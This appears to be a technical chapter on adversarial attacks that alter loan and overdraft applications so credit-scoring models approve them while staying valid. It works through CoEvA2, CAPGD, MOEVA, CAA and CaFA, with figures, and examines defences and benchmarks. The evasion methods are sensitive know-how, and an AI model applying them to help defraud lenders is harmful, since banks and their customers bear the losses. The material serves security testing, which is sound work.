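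An evolutionary search only requires a way to tell which of two records scores better. That score can also account for broken rules. Maxime Cordy, one of the method's designers, makes this point in TechTalks' *The challenges of adversarial machine learning in constrained-feature applications* (2022).

The method is called CoEvA2, for Constrained Evolutionary Adversarial Attack. It starts from one rejected request and creates 40 candidates by giving the mutable fields random values. These values respect each field's range and categories but may break the rules that link fields. The program then gives each candidate *x* a fitness score, where lower is better:

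$$\text{fitness}(x) = 2\,p(x) + d(x, x_0) + \frac{100}{a(x)} + 1000\,v(x)$$

Here *p* is the forest's probability that the request belongs in the rejected class, *d* is the Euclidean distance from the original record *x*₀, *a* is the requested amount, and *v* is the average size of the rule violations. The weights reflect the bank's priorities, with validity first and potential loss second.

Next, the program draws candidates in pairs and keeps the better of each pair, which removes half the population. It refills the population by crossover, which blends the fields of two survivors into new candidates. Mutation then changes each mutable field of the new candidates with a probability of 1/16, which changes one field per candidate on average. After 10,000 generations, the program returns the candidates that satisfy all the rules. MoEvA2, a later general version by Simonetto and colleagues,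 drops the amount objective and treats the other three separately instead of adding them up.

### One generation by hand

In this invented example, the customer earns 3,000 a month, the bank allows overdrafts of up to 10,000, and the forest rejects any request to which it assigns a probability of 0.40 or more. The only rule is the formula for the indebtedness rate. The score counts amounts as a share of 10,000 and repayments as a share of income.

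| Record | Amount | Monthly repayments | Indebtedness rate | Probability | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 900 | 30% | 0.60 | |
| A | 5,000 | 600 | 20% | 0.45 | 201.2 |
| B | 8,000 | 900 | 10% | 0.30 | 326.2 |
| C | 4,000 | 900 | 30% | 0.62 | 251.4 |
| D, bred from A and C | 7,000 | 540 | 18% | 0.38 | 144.1 |

Candidate A's fitness is 2 × 0.45 for the probability, 0.33 for the distance and 100/0.5 for the amount, with no penalty because 600/3,000 is 20%. B is the only one of the first three that the forest would approve, but its repayments imply a rate of 30%, not 10%, and the gap of 0.20 adds a penalty of 200 points. If the program draws the pairs A–B and B–C, A and C survive.

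CoEvA2 uses simulated binary crossover, which computes each field of a new candidate from its parents' values *a* and *c*:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+\beta)\,a + (1-\beta)\,c\right]$$

The number β is random. With β = 1.4, the child has an amount of 5,200, repayments of 540 and a rate of 18%. Mutation then raises the amount to 7,000, which gives D. The rate is now below a 19% split in the forest, and the probability falls to 0.38. D is valid, the forest would approve it, and its requested amount is higher than either parent's.

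D satisfies the rule because β was the same for every field. With a separate β for each field, most children would be slightly inconsistent, and selection would have to remove the inconsistency over many generations. On the bank's data, the successful runs satisfied the rules after about 100 generations. Within 200 generations, they also reached the largest overdraft the system permits.

### What the search found

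The forest had correctly rejected 19,274 of the test requests. Ghamizi and colleagues ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 of these and repeated the search with some of the objectives removed. The table shows the share of starting requests for which each version of the search succeeded.

| Objectives | Valid | Decision changed | Both | Both, and over 1,000 currency units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |
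| All except closeness | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| All except amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |

With all four objectives, the search found a feasible flip for 17.2% of the requests. The headline figure of 8.45%, or 338 requests, counts only overdrafts above 1,000 currency units, which the study treats as the smallest worth considering. Elsewhere, the paper gives the count as 341.

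The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples. These are probably variants of the same 338 requests, since 338 times a final population of 40 is 13,520. The number of requests is therefore a better guide to the bank's exposure than the number of examples.

Surprisingly, a search for valid records alone found none. According to the paper, the original request is valid, so a search that stays near it is more likely to find other valid records. Without the distance term, candidates moved away from the original and rarely returned. Some in the rules-only search ended up more than 1,000 units away, far enough that even a weight of 1 would have mattered.

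An outside attacker could hardly repeat this search, which makes about 200,000 queries per request (20 new candidates in each of 10,000 generations) and uses the forest's exact probability each time. A customer would have to attempt a payment for every query and would learn only whether the bank approved it. The 8.45% therefore applies to someone with a copy of the model, such as an insider.

The test also freezes every field that aggregates a customer's history, so it misses changes she could make to some of those fields through real transactions over several months. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) addresses this problem for card fraud by carrying changes in the raw data through to the aggregated fields during training.

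### Retraining the forest

To defend the model, Ghamizi and colleagues labelled 4,000 of the altered requests as rejections and retrained the forest with them included. They then ran CoEvA2 from 4,000 new starting requests, and it found no valid adversarial examples.

This shows only that the retrained forest resists CoEvA2 with the same settings. In the successful runs, the amount always rose to the permitted maximum, so the forest may have learned little more than to reject requests near that maximum. CoEvA2 would then fail because its weights keep pushing the amount up, but a customer who asked for half as much might still succeed.

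The paper reports no attack with different weights. It also doesn't report the new forest's accuracy on ordinary requests, which matters because a forest that rejected everyone would also have passed the test.

A second attack is informative only if it works differently enough from the first. In experiments by Niewzwaag and colleagues, a defence carried over almost completely between FGSM and PGD, which both follow the gradient, but did little against random noise. For the overdraft model, one useful next test would lower the weight on the amount, and another would use a different search method.

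The bank can still benefit from the new forest without fully trusting it. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest running both forests side by side and treating a request as suspicious if the original approves it and the new one rejects it. In all other cases, the bank follows the original. This requires some extra checks, and the bank can estimate how many by counting how often the two forests' decisions differ on honest requests.

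### Human reviewers

Employees at this bank review only the requests that the model rejects, and they can overrule it. An altered request that gets past the model therefore never reaches a reviewer, and one that the model rejects may still be approved. For review to block altered requests, employees would also have to check some approvals, such as the largest ones or those on which the two forests give different results. Reviewing the largest would catch the requests that CoEvA2 produced. An attacker who learned the limit for automatic approval could ask for slightly less, but the limit would still cap the loss on each request.

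If an altered request did reach a reviewer, its distance from the original would not reliably predict whether she noticed anything, because she doesn't see the original. She can compare the request with the customer's history, documents and what she knows of similar customers.

In the worked example, asking for 3,400 instead of 2,000 moves the record by 0.14. Cutting the monthly repayments from 900 to 600, with the rate adjusted to match, moves it equally far. The request for 3,400 might look ordinary, but a reviewer could well ask how the customer's repayments fell by a third since last month.

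A better measure would account for how easily the bank can verify each field and how rare the combination of values is among real customers. It would also need testing on reviewers. The bank's staff verified many of CoEvA2's records, but the paper doesn't report how many, or whether a reviewer would have approved them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons as high-risk. It excludes systems that detect financial fraud from this category, as slides from the Bank of Finland explain. An overdraft model for private customers is therefore high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on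 AI, postponed these duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. They will apply to a model already in service before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

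## Attacks that keep loan records consistent: the LendingClub benchmark

BGL BNP Paribas keeps its overdraft data confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun the CoEvA2 tests or try another attack on the same forest. The University of Luxembourg group behind CoEvA2 has since built LCLD, a public test based on LendingClub's loans, and used it to compare attacks that respect the rules of a record. On LCLD, the same networks look perfectly safe under one attack and nearly defenceless under another.

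### The loans and their rules

LendingClub's raw file has 151 columns, and every row is a loan the company approved. Simonetto and colleagues kept only loans that were either paid in full or charged off, which means the lender gave up on collecting the rest. A model has to predict from the application which of the two happened. The researchers removed columns that were empty for more than 30% of the training loans. They also removed anything LendingClub learned only after the application, because a column such as the amount repaid so far would make the prediction trivial. They warn that most of the prepared versions in circulation have a leak of this kind.

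That leaves 28 fields, which become 47 columns after one-hot encoding. The dataset has 1,220,092 loans, slightly fewer than in FraudBench's version, and about a quarter of them form the test set. Defaults are hard to predict from these fields, and both a small neural network and a random forest reach a ROC AUC of only 0.72.

The papers call the starting points of their attacks "rejected loans", but LendingClub approved all of them. They are loans that ended in default and that the researchers' own model would have rejected. The data doesn't include applicants whom LendingClub turned away, so the benchmark doesn't measure how easily they could have changed the company's decision.

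The rules are the 94 range limits (two for each of the 47 columns), 19 immutable columns and ten relations listed earlier. Simonetto and colleagues count nine relations in one part of *TabularBench* and ten in another. Of the ten, three are linear and seven are nonlinear. The rule on open and total accounts is linear because it only compares two fields, while the instalment formula is nonlinear because it multiplies the loan amount by powers of the interest rate.

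### From a rule to a penalty

Simonetto and colleagues turn each rule into a penalty, a number that is zero when the rule holds and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it. An attack can use the penalty to fix a broken record, whereas a yes-or-no check gives no hint about what to change. The right-hand column below applies this to the impossible record from the FraudBench section, which had an $11,000 loan, a $300 instalment and a term that was 60% one contract and 40% another.

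| Rule | Penalty | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* ≤ *b* | max(0, *a* − *b*) | 12.4 open accounts, 11.5 in total: 0.9 |
| *a* = *b* | The gap between *a* and *b* | $300.00 paid, $365.36 due: 65.36 |
| *a* is one of several values | The gap to the nearest value | 45.6 months, where 36 and 60 exist: 9.6 |

Penalties add up when two rules must both hold, but only the smaller one counts when satisfying either rule is enough. The penalties in the table total 75.86, mostly from the instalment, because dollars are smaller units than accounts. If a tester adds penalties in raw units, the attack will mainly reduce the instalment penalty and do little to reduce the accounts penalty.

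Constrained Projected Gradient Descent, or CPGD, subtracts these penalties from the error that ordinary PGD maximises:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell(f(x), y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

Suppose one more open account would raise the model's error by 0.3. While the record breaks the rule by having more open accounts than total accounts, each further open account adds 1 to the penalty. The net effect is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, so the next step lowers the number of open accounts. Once the rule holds, the penalty disappears and the attack raises the number again. The attack can therefore move back and forth across the limit, and the final record may satisfy the rule or break it.

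An equation is harder to satisfy this way. Only one instalment amount brings the penalty to zero, and a step of fixed size will usually overshoot it. CPGD partly avoids this with a repair function, which it applies to rules whose penalties don't suit gradient steps.

In the 2021 experiments on 4,000 loans, plain PGD fooled the network on 22.20% of them, but never with a valid record. The researchers then passed PGD's output to a commercial solver, which looks for the nearest valid record. The solver found one for 2.43% of the loans, and the network classified all of those correctly. CPGD did better, fooling the network with a valid record for 9.85% of the loans.

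### What CAPGD changes

CAPGD, the attack FraudBench borrowed, is the 2024 successor to CPGD. Simonetto and colleagues suspected that CPGD failed because its step sizes follow a fixed schedule, whether or not the attack is making progress.

CAPGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set checkpoints. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if the best value has not improved since then and the last checkpoint did not halve the step size. In a run of ten iterations, the first checkpoint comes after three steps, so one step that fails to raise the objective is enough to halve the step size.

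The attack also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the newly proposed step with 25% of the previous move. If the last move raised the loan amount by $800 and the new gradient step would cut it by $400, the attack cuts it by $100. This smooths out the back-and-forth around a boundary.

CAPGD runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, because the original may lie in a region where every promising direction leads to invalid records. After each step, it recomputes every field that a rule defines by a formula, such as the instalment.

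Removing this repair weakened the attack on TabNet and on the other LCLD networks. Under attack, one of the other networks kept 17.9% accuracy without the repair and 2.6% with it. Removing the repair made no noticeable difference on a dataset of phishing web addresses, because the rules there are inequalities and if-then conditions, which contain nothing to recompute.

### MOEVA and the combined attack

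MOEVA is a later spelling of MoEvA2, the general version of CoEvA2 from 2021. It compares candidates on the model's probability of default, the distance from the original record and the sum of the penalties, so nobody has to choose new weights for each dataset:

| Candidate | Probability of default | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| R | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.2 |

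In this invented example, Q is better than R in every column, so MOEVA can discard R. P is closer to the original and Q is closer to approval, so neither is better in every column. MOEVA keeps both and fills its remaining places with candidates that have a range of different trade-offs.

The search begins with copies of the original loan, whereas CoEvA2 began with random values. Simonetto and colleagues found this more effective because the original already satisfies the rules. Each new candidate copies every field unchanged from one of its two parents, so whole numbers stay whole, which CoEvA2's blending of the parents' values did not ensure. A candidate can still break an equation if it takes its loan amount from one parent and its instalment from the other.

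The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every loan, then runs MOEVA only on those where CAPGD failed. A flipped prediction counts as a success only if the altered loan is feasible and the change stays within the budget. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier version that also included CPGD. The later paper dropped CPGD because CAPGD succeeded on every record where CPGD did.

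### The 2024 results

Simonetto and colleagues tested five neural networks designed for tabular data. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network give some columns more weight than others. RLN learns how strongly to limit each of its weights, STG learns gates that can switch input columns off, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. Attacks could change a record by an L2 distance of at most 0.5, and the gradient attacks ran for ten iterations.

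"Accuracy" here is the percentage of defaulters that the model catches, because the attacks start only from loans that ended in default.

| Network | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

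A tester who stopped at CPGD would have reported that all five networks were perfectly robust. CPGD was too weak to find the valid records that fool the networks, and a failed attack gives the same test result as a robust network. This differs from the mistake of counting or filtering impossible records, because CPGD takes every rule into account and penalises violations.

Both of the stronger attacks are useful, because CAPGD beat MOEVA easily on VIME and MOEVA beat CAPGD on TabTransformer. Running CAPGD before MOEVA, as CAA does, also saves time. On RLN, CAA took about 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MOEVA alone. On STG, it took 57 seconds compared with 60, because MOEVA still had to attack most of the records.

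The CPGD column needs some explanation, because the same attack had reached 9.85% of the loans in 2021, on a different network and with a smaller budget of 0.2. It had 1,000 iterations then and only ten in 2024. The published schedule shrinks the step tenfold at regular intervals, and over a ten-iteration run this happens at every iteration. The steps are then 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, as fractions of the budget *ε*, and their sum is

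$$\epsilon\,(0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + \dots) < 0.112\,\epsilon$$

If the program scales each gradient to length one, as PGD with an L2 budget normally does, CPGD could use only a ninth of its budget. With 1,000 iterations, the first 142 steps are each a tenth of the budget, enough to reach the edge many times over. So the zeros probably reflect the step schedule more than penalties as a method. In the component tests, CAPGD without its adaptive step still brought RLN down to 1.1%, but this cannot settle the question because the paper does not give the step size it used instead.

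### How far to trust the strongest attack

CAA can miss feasible flips too. The comparison included BF\*, an older search that handles categories and whole numbers but not relations between fields. It left STG at 53.0%, slightly below CAA's 53.6%, so it found valid records that CAA had missed.

Larger budgets give a clearer sign that CAA misses some successful attacks. Any record within a distance of 1 is also within a distance of 5, so a perfect search could never do worse with the larger budget. CAA did worse against STG, which fell to 38.5% with a budget of 1 but only to 48.9% with a budget of 5, and against TabTransformer, which went from 2.2% to 7.1%. CAPGD's first step and the region from which it draws its random start both grow with the budget, so with a budget of 5 it may begin too far from any useful record. Each figure in the table is therefore an upper limit on the model's true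 robustness.

Search time can also matter. On a network traffic dataset with 360 rules, the gradient attacks had no effect on any of the five networks, and 100 generations of MOEVA left RLN at 94.0%. That figure fell below 40% with 200 generations and to zero with 1,000. Longer searches made no such difference on LCLD, so STG's result there isn't just due to stopping the search too early.

STG may resist because its gates have switched off many of the columns that the attack can change. That would fit Zeng and colleagues' finding that a model is more vulnerable the more it relies on such columns. The paper does not report which columns STG kept, so a lender considering STG should check.

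### TabularBench and the effect of defences

Simonetto and colleagues made CAA a standard test in *TabularBench*, a public leaderboard with downloadable datasets, rules and trained models. The benchmark covers five tasks, of which only LCLD is financial. The researchers trained each network design with and without adversarial training, and with and without extra synthetic records from one of six generators. Their detailed results cover 270 models.

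An attack that ignored the rules changed no LCLD model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Because the benchmark counts an invalid record as a failed attack, this matches FraudBench's result with filtering, but across a much wider range of models.

Adversarial training helped some networks a lot and ruined others. The table shows the percentage of defaulters caught with no attack and under CAA. The last column is the percentage of all borrowers that the model would reject, calculated from the published precision and recall as 20.1% × recall / precision, where 20.1% is the share of borrowers who default.

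| Network and training | No attack | CAA | Borrowers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, standard | 69.5 | 7.9 | 45 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial | 73.9 | 70.3 | 51 |
| TabTransformer, adversarial with CTGAN data | 79.5 | 78.5 | 60 |
| RLN, standard | 68.3 | 0.0 | 43 |
| RLN, adversarial | 69.5 | 63.0 | 45 |
| VIME, standard | 67.0 | 2.4 | 42 |
| VIME, adversarial | 65.5 | 10.4 | 41 |
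| VIME, adversarial with TVAE data | 67.8 | 66.1 | 45 |
| STG, standard | 66.4 | 53.6 | 42 |
| STG, adversarial | 15.6 | 12.1 | 8 |
| TabNet, standard | 67.4 | 0.4 | 41 |
| TabNet, adversarial | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| TabNet, adversarial with GOGGLE data | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |

The model with the best score in the table rejects every applicant. No attack can get a defaulter approved, so the model scores 100%, but it is useless to a lender. The benchmark's headline measure cannot detect this failure because it excludes borrowers who repay. Adversarial training of the same network without synthetic data produced the opposite failure, a model that approves everyone.

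The same problem affects less extreme models. Adding synthetic loans from CTGAN, a generative neural network, raised TabTransformer's score under attack from 70.3% to 78.5%, but it also raised the share of borrowers the model rejected from 51% to 60%. Much of the gain in score may come from a stricter threshold. RLN's rise from zero to 63.0% is hard to explain this way, since its rejection rate hardly changed. VIME also improved, from 10.4% to 66.1%, with synthetic loans from TVAE, another generator, while its rejection rate rose only from 41% to 45%.

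This is better evidence for adversarial training than FraudBench offers, because the test attacks differ from the one used in training. The networks were trained on records generated with PGD, then tested against a stronger gradient attack and an evolutionary search. The benchmark does not include adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and its creators list this as a limitation.

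Synthetic data gave little protection without adversarial training. TabTransformer's accuracy under attack stayed at or below 10.1% with all six generators, and RLN's stayed at or below 0.5%. With adversarial training, the best generator depended on the network. RLN gained about one point from TVAE data and lost 9 to 31 points with each of the others.

Among the LCLD models with adversarial training, those that caught more defaulters without an attack also tended to catch more under attack, with a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.15 among the models with standard training. Some of the 0.76 correlation may come only from differences in how many borrowers the models reject, because a stricter threshold catches more defaulters both with and without an attack. Picking the most accurate adversarially trained model therefore won't necessarily give a tester a robust one. A fair comparison would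 set every model's threshold to reject the same share of borrowers before the attack.

### A defence that may exploit the test

In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues proposed another defence, which adds new columns to the table. Each column is based on two important mutable fields, and its value is 1 if exactly one of them is above its average and 0 otherwise. A new rule requires each column to agree with its two fields. On the LCLD network, the defence cut MOEVA's success from 97.48% to 80.43%, about as much as adversarial training did.

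The columns probably would not stop a borrower, because the lender's software would compute them from her application. If she reports an above-average income, the software updates the column and the record remains valid.

In the test, the attack has to change the column itself. Changing it from 0 to 1 uses a distance of 1, but the attack's whole budget was 0.2. If the distance includes the added columns, as the definition implies, an attack could not move either field across its average without breaking the rule or exceeding the budget, unless both fields crossed together. The measured protection would then come mostly from counting a derived field against the budget. A tester could check this by recomputing the added columns after every step and leaving them out of the distance.

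### What a budget of 0.5 means to a lender

The distance in these experiments covers all 47 encoded columns, each scaled from 0 to 1. Simonetto and colleagues give the largest possible distance as 6.86, the square root of 47. A budget of 0.5 is small relative to that maximum, but it still allows some absurd changes while ruling out some ordinary ones.

Given the ranges in Niewzwaag and colleagues' LendingClub data, an attack that used its whole budget on the loan amount could change it by up to $19,750, or slightly less after accounting for the matching change in the instalment. The same budget would allow a $4.35 million increase in income.

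An attack cannot change the purpose of the loan, however, because that sets one category column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of √2 (about 1.41), which is more than the budget allows. Switching the term from 36 to 60 months crosses its full range, a distance of 1, and the instalment has to change too, so even a budget of 1 would not be enough. A borrower can make either change by ticking a different box, so the test excludes much of what an applicant would try first, as with merchant categories in FraudBench.

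The large permitted changes also make it less plausible that an altered record keeps its true label, as Simonetto and colleagues assume in the 2023 paper. A borrower who asks for $500 instead of $20,000 may well repay, so a model that approves the smaller loan has not obviously made a mistake.

Most of the networks remain vulnerable when the attack has a smaller budget. At 0.25, CAA brought RLN to 0.0%, TabNet to 0.7%, VIME to 17.0% and TabTransformer to 23.8%. The weakness is real in the sense that many nearby records satisfy the rules and change the decision. But a lender can't tell from these percentages whether the attack succeeded with a slightly smaller loan or an income of several million dollars. Reporting the typical change to each field, in its own units, would answer that without new experiments.

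### Boosted trees, money and the attacker's knowledge

*TabularBench* trains XGBoost on LCLD but never attacks it, although MOEVA can run on trees. XGBoost's ROC AUC of 0.723 is slightly higher than that of any of the five networks, so a lender could easily prefer it to all the models on the leaderboard.

The closest evidence comes from the 2021 random forest. MOEVA found a feasible flip for 41.51% of the loans, compared with 97.48% for the neural network with the same budget. The forest may be safer, or the search may have had less to guide it, since most small changes leave a forest's score unchanged. Retraining the forest on attacked loans reduced its figure to 3.90%, while a similar defence with about 94,000 attacked loans left the network at 82.00%. Boosted trees may behave differently from either model, and FraudBench's two black-box attacks gave such different results on XGBoost that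 one attack would not be enough to judge it.

The benchmark also doesn't account for loan size. An attack that gets a $1,000 loan approved counts the same as one that gets a $35,000 loan approved, even if the first began as a request for $15,000. An attack that shrinks loans could therefore sharply reduce the percentage of defaulters caught while also reducing the lender's possible loss. Adding up the approved amounts before and after the attack would show whether this happens.

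The benchmark also tests only the best-informed attacker, who has a copy of the network and knows every rule. In the 2023 paper, Simonetto and colleagues set out ten levels of attacker knowledge, which combine knowing or not knowing the rules with five kinds of access. These range from the full model and its training data to only a separate dataset of similar loans. In between, an attacker can query the model, or train a substitute on the same data and hope that attacks that work on the substitute also work on the original. A borrower who applies once a year has close to the lowest level of knowledge, but a loan broker who submits thousands of applications and sees the decisions could build a useful substitute. A lender that wants to use the leaderboard should repeat the attack assuming the access its own applicants or brokers have and the rules they could plausibly work out.

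## Learning the validity rules from the data: CaFA

Researchers worked out and wrote down LCLD's ten relations between fields, but few tables come with such a list. For *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) looked for real datasets with at least three known rules and found six. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that only 28 enforced relations between fields. Fourteen of those 28 used hand-written rules, and five extracted rules from the data.

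A hand-written rule can also be false, as the debt-below-income rule is, and an attack's measured success depends on which records the rules count as valid. CaFA, built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, learns its rules from the table. It mines candidate rules, selects some of them, attacks the model, and then uses a solver to repair the attacked records.

### A rule about two records

The mined rules are denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. A denial constraint is a list of comparisons between two records that can never all be true together:

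$$\forall x, x' : \ \neg\,(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge \dots \wedge p_k)$$

Each *p* compares a field of record *x* with a field of record *x′*, using =, ≠, <, >, ≤ or ≥. Loans, for example, obey this one:

$$\neg\,(L \ge L' \ \wedge\ r \ge r' \ \wedge\ T \le T' \ \wedge\ I < I')$$

If one loan is at least as large as another, has at least as high an interest rate and is repaid over the same time or less, its instalment cannot be smaller. The table compares an attacked record with a real loan to check this rule.

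| Field | Attacked record | Real loan | Comparison | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $11,000 | $10,000 | At least as large | Yes |
| Interest rate | 12% | 12% | At least as high | Yes |
| Term | 36 months | 36 months | No longer | Yes |
| Instalment | $300.00 | $332.14 | Smaller | Yes |

All four comparisons are true, so the attacked record breaks the rule. A program could find this rule without knowing the instalment formula, because real loans follow it. But the rule is weaker than the formula. An instalment of $340 would pass this check, although the correct figure is $365.36, and only a comparison with a real loan closer to $11,000 would reveal the error.

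CaFA compares records in pairs and, to save computing time, compares each field only with the same field in the other record. That makes it hard to express the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts. The nearest equivalent would be that no borrower has more open accounts than another but fewer in total. Many ordinary pairs break that rule, such as one borrower with 12 open accounts out of 15 and another with 10 out of 24, so CaFA would have to add further conditions to make it hold. It can sometimes do so. On a table of web pages, Ben-Tov and colleagues report that the mined rules reflected the fact that a web address cannot contain more digits than characters.

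### Mining and selecting the rules

CaFA mines rules with an existing algorithm, FastADC, and accepts a rule if no more than 1% of the training data violates it. This tolerance allows for errors in the data. As Livshits, Heidari and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, it also keeps good rules that have a few genuine exceptions and avoids contrived rules that fit the data too closely.

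An earlier method, from *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), allowed no exceptions to a rule. It used an algorithm by Leslie Valiant that starts with every rule of a fixed form and deletes each one that a training record breaks. A single malformed record can therefore eliminate a true rule, and a false rule survives if the training data contain no counterexample.

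Checking a denial constraint in full means comparing the attacked record with every training record. With 5,000 rules and about 39,000 training records, that is nearly 200 million checks per attacked record, so CaFA does only some of them. It takes the 10,000 shortest rules and scores them on brevity, how much of the data supports them and how rarely real records break them. It then keeps the best 5,000 and pairs each with one real record that fits it well. If that record were the $10,000 loan above, the rule would become a fixed requirement that a loan of at least $10,000, at 12% or more, over 36 months or less, has an instalment of at least $332.14.

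The selection still needs some human judgement. Ben-Tov and colleagues set the score's weights by looking at the rankings that different weights produced.

### Soundness and completeness

The two measures of a rule set, completeness and soundness, can be written as shares:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{valid records that pass}}{\text{all valid records}}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \frac{\text{invalid records caught}}{\text{all invalid records}}$$

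Suppose an attack alters ten loan applications and the model misjudges all ten. Four of the altered records are invalid because the instalment doesn't match the loan. The other six are valid, including two from retired applicants who live on savings and truthfully report no income. One tester uses an incomplete set of rules, which includes a false rule that income must be above zero. Another uses an unsound set, which lacks the instalment rule.

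| Altered records | In fact | Incomplete set | Unsound set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary applications | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 2 retired applicants with no income | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| 4 with a wrong instalment | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
| Feasible flips counted | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The model's true robust accuracy is 40%. The incomplete set puts it at 60%, which makes the model look safer than it is, and the unsound set puts it at zero. A set with both faults can still give the right total by rejecting two valid records and accepting two invalid ones.

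To measure completeness, Ben-Tov and colleagues counted how many held-out real records satisfied all the rules. For soundness, they took real records, changed each one to break a trusted hand-written rule, and counted how many of the broken records the mined rules caught. These are the results on a table of bank customers:

| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
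| Valiant's algorithm | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Top 100 denial constraints | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Top 5,000 | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Top 7,000, each with 500 comparison records | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100.0% |

CaFA uses the set of 5,000 rules because it had the best balance of soundness and completeness. On the same bank records and with the same attack method, CaFA succeeded about 78% of the time with a poor set of rules and about 30% with a good one. Most of the difference is probably due to impossible records that the poor set let through, since soundness rose far more than completeness fell. But the better set also rejects 11.7% of real customers before any attack, so some of the drop may come from rejecting valid attack records, which would make the model look safer than it is.

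The soundness figure also has a weakness, because real people can break two of the four trusted rules for this table. One requires every student to be single and no older than 35, and the other requires every administrative worker to have exactly a secondary education. A married 40-year-old student would break the first rule, as 0.2% of the records do. Each trusted rule counts for a quarter of the score, so half of the score measures the ability to reject people who are merely uncommon.

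### The attack and the repair

The attack, TabPGD, is a version of PGD that scales each step to the field's range. Numeric fields may move by at most a thirtieth of their range. On the LendingClub ranges given earlier, that would be about $1,300 for a loan amount and $290,000 for an income, so extreme values still distort the limit. For categories, TabPGD adds up the gradients over successive steps and switches fully to the category with the largest total. It can therefore change a loan's purpose, a change that FraudBench's category repair always reversed.

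An optional stage reduces the number of fields changed. It reruns TabPGD up to 30 times, and each time it freezes the field that contributed least to the previous result.

CaFA then passes the record to Z3, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Z3 may change a few fields while the others stay fixed. CaFA uses binary search to find the smallest number of free fields that allows a solution, up to half of the total. The formulas include the mined rules and the limits on each change but not the model, so the repair can undo the attack's effect on the model's decision.

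On the bank table, the attack with the extra stage changed 78.1% of decisions before the repair, but only 16.0% of the records both changed the decision and satisfied the rules. After the repair, the share of changed decisions fell to 44.7%, but the share of records meeting both conditions rose to 27.3%. About a third of the records still broke a rule because Z3 could not fix them within its limits.

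### Results against earlier attacks

Ben-Tov and colleagues used three public datasets, none of which concerns credit or fraud. One contains features of phishing and legitimate web pages, another records whether bank customers bought a product, and the third, Adult, records whether people earn above a certain income. The table gives the percentage of records that each attack successfully altered to fool an ordinary neural network while satisfying the mined rules. The number in brackets is the average number of fields changed in the successful cases, where the paper reports it.

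| Attack | Phishing (10 fields) | Bank (11 fields) | Adult (13 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaFA | 67.0 (5.5) | 28.4 (6.7) | 32.5 (5.1) |
| CaFA with fewer fields | 58.5 (3.1) | 27.3 (4.1) | 32.4 (3.2) |
| MoEvA2 | 43.5 (2.0) | 8.8 (2.8) | 20.5 (6.0) |
| CPGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| PGD with the solver | 2.3 | 14.1 (7.9) | 8.5 (9.7) |

CaFA had the highest success rate on all three datasets. MoEvA2 changed fewer fields on two of them but changed their values much more. Its largest change averaged 20% of a field's range on the phishing data, compared with 2% for the version of CaFA that changes fewer fields. The researchers also attacked TabNet, where that version of CaFA succeeded on 17.6% to 44.1% of records and MoEvA2 on 12.6% to 37.3%.

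The attack may not have caused some of these successes. The published definition counts any altered record that the network misclassifies, and the network already misclassified 11% of bank customers. Unless the test excluded those customers, MoEvA2 and CPGD achieved almost nothing on the bank data, and CaFA's real gain was closer to 17 points than 28.

CaFA, a stronger attack, also overturned the conclusion by Sheatsley and colleagues that validity rules make models considerably more robust. Their attacks had succeeded on at most 60% of phishing records, while CaFA succeeded on 87.6% under the same kind of rules. That figure probably includes some impossible records, because rules from Valiant's algorithm catch few of them, at least on the bank table. It still shows that the robustness found earlier came largely from a weak attack, as with CPGD on LCLD.

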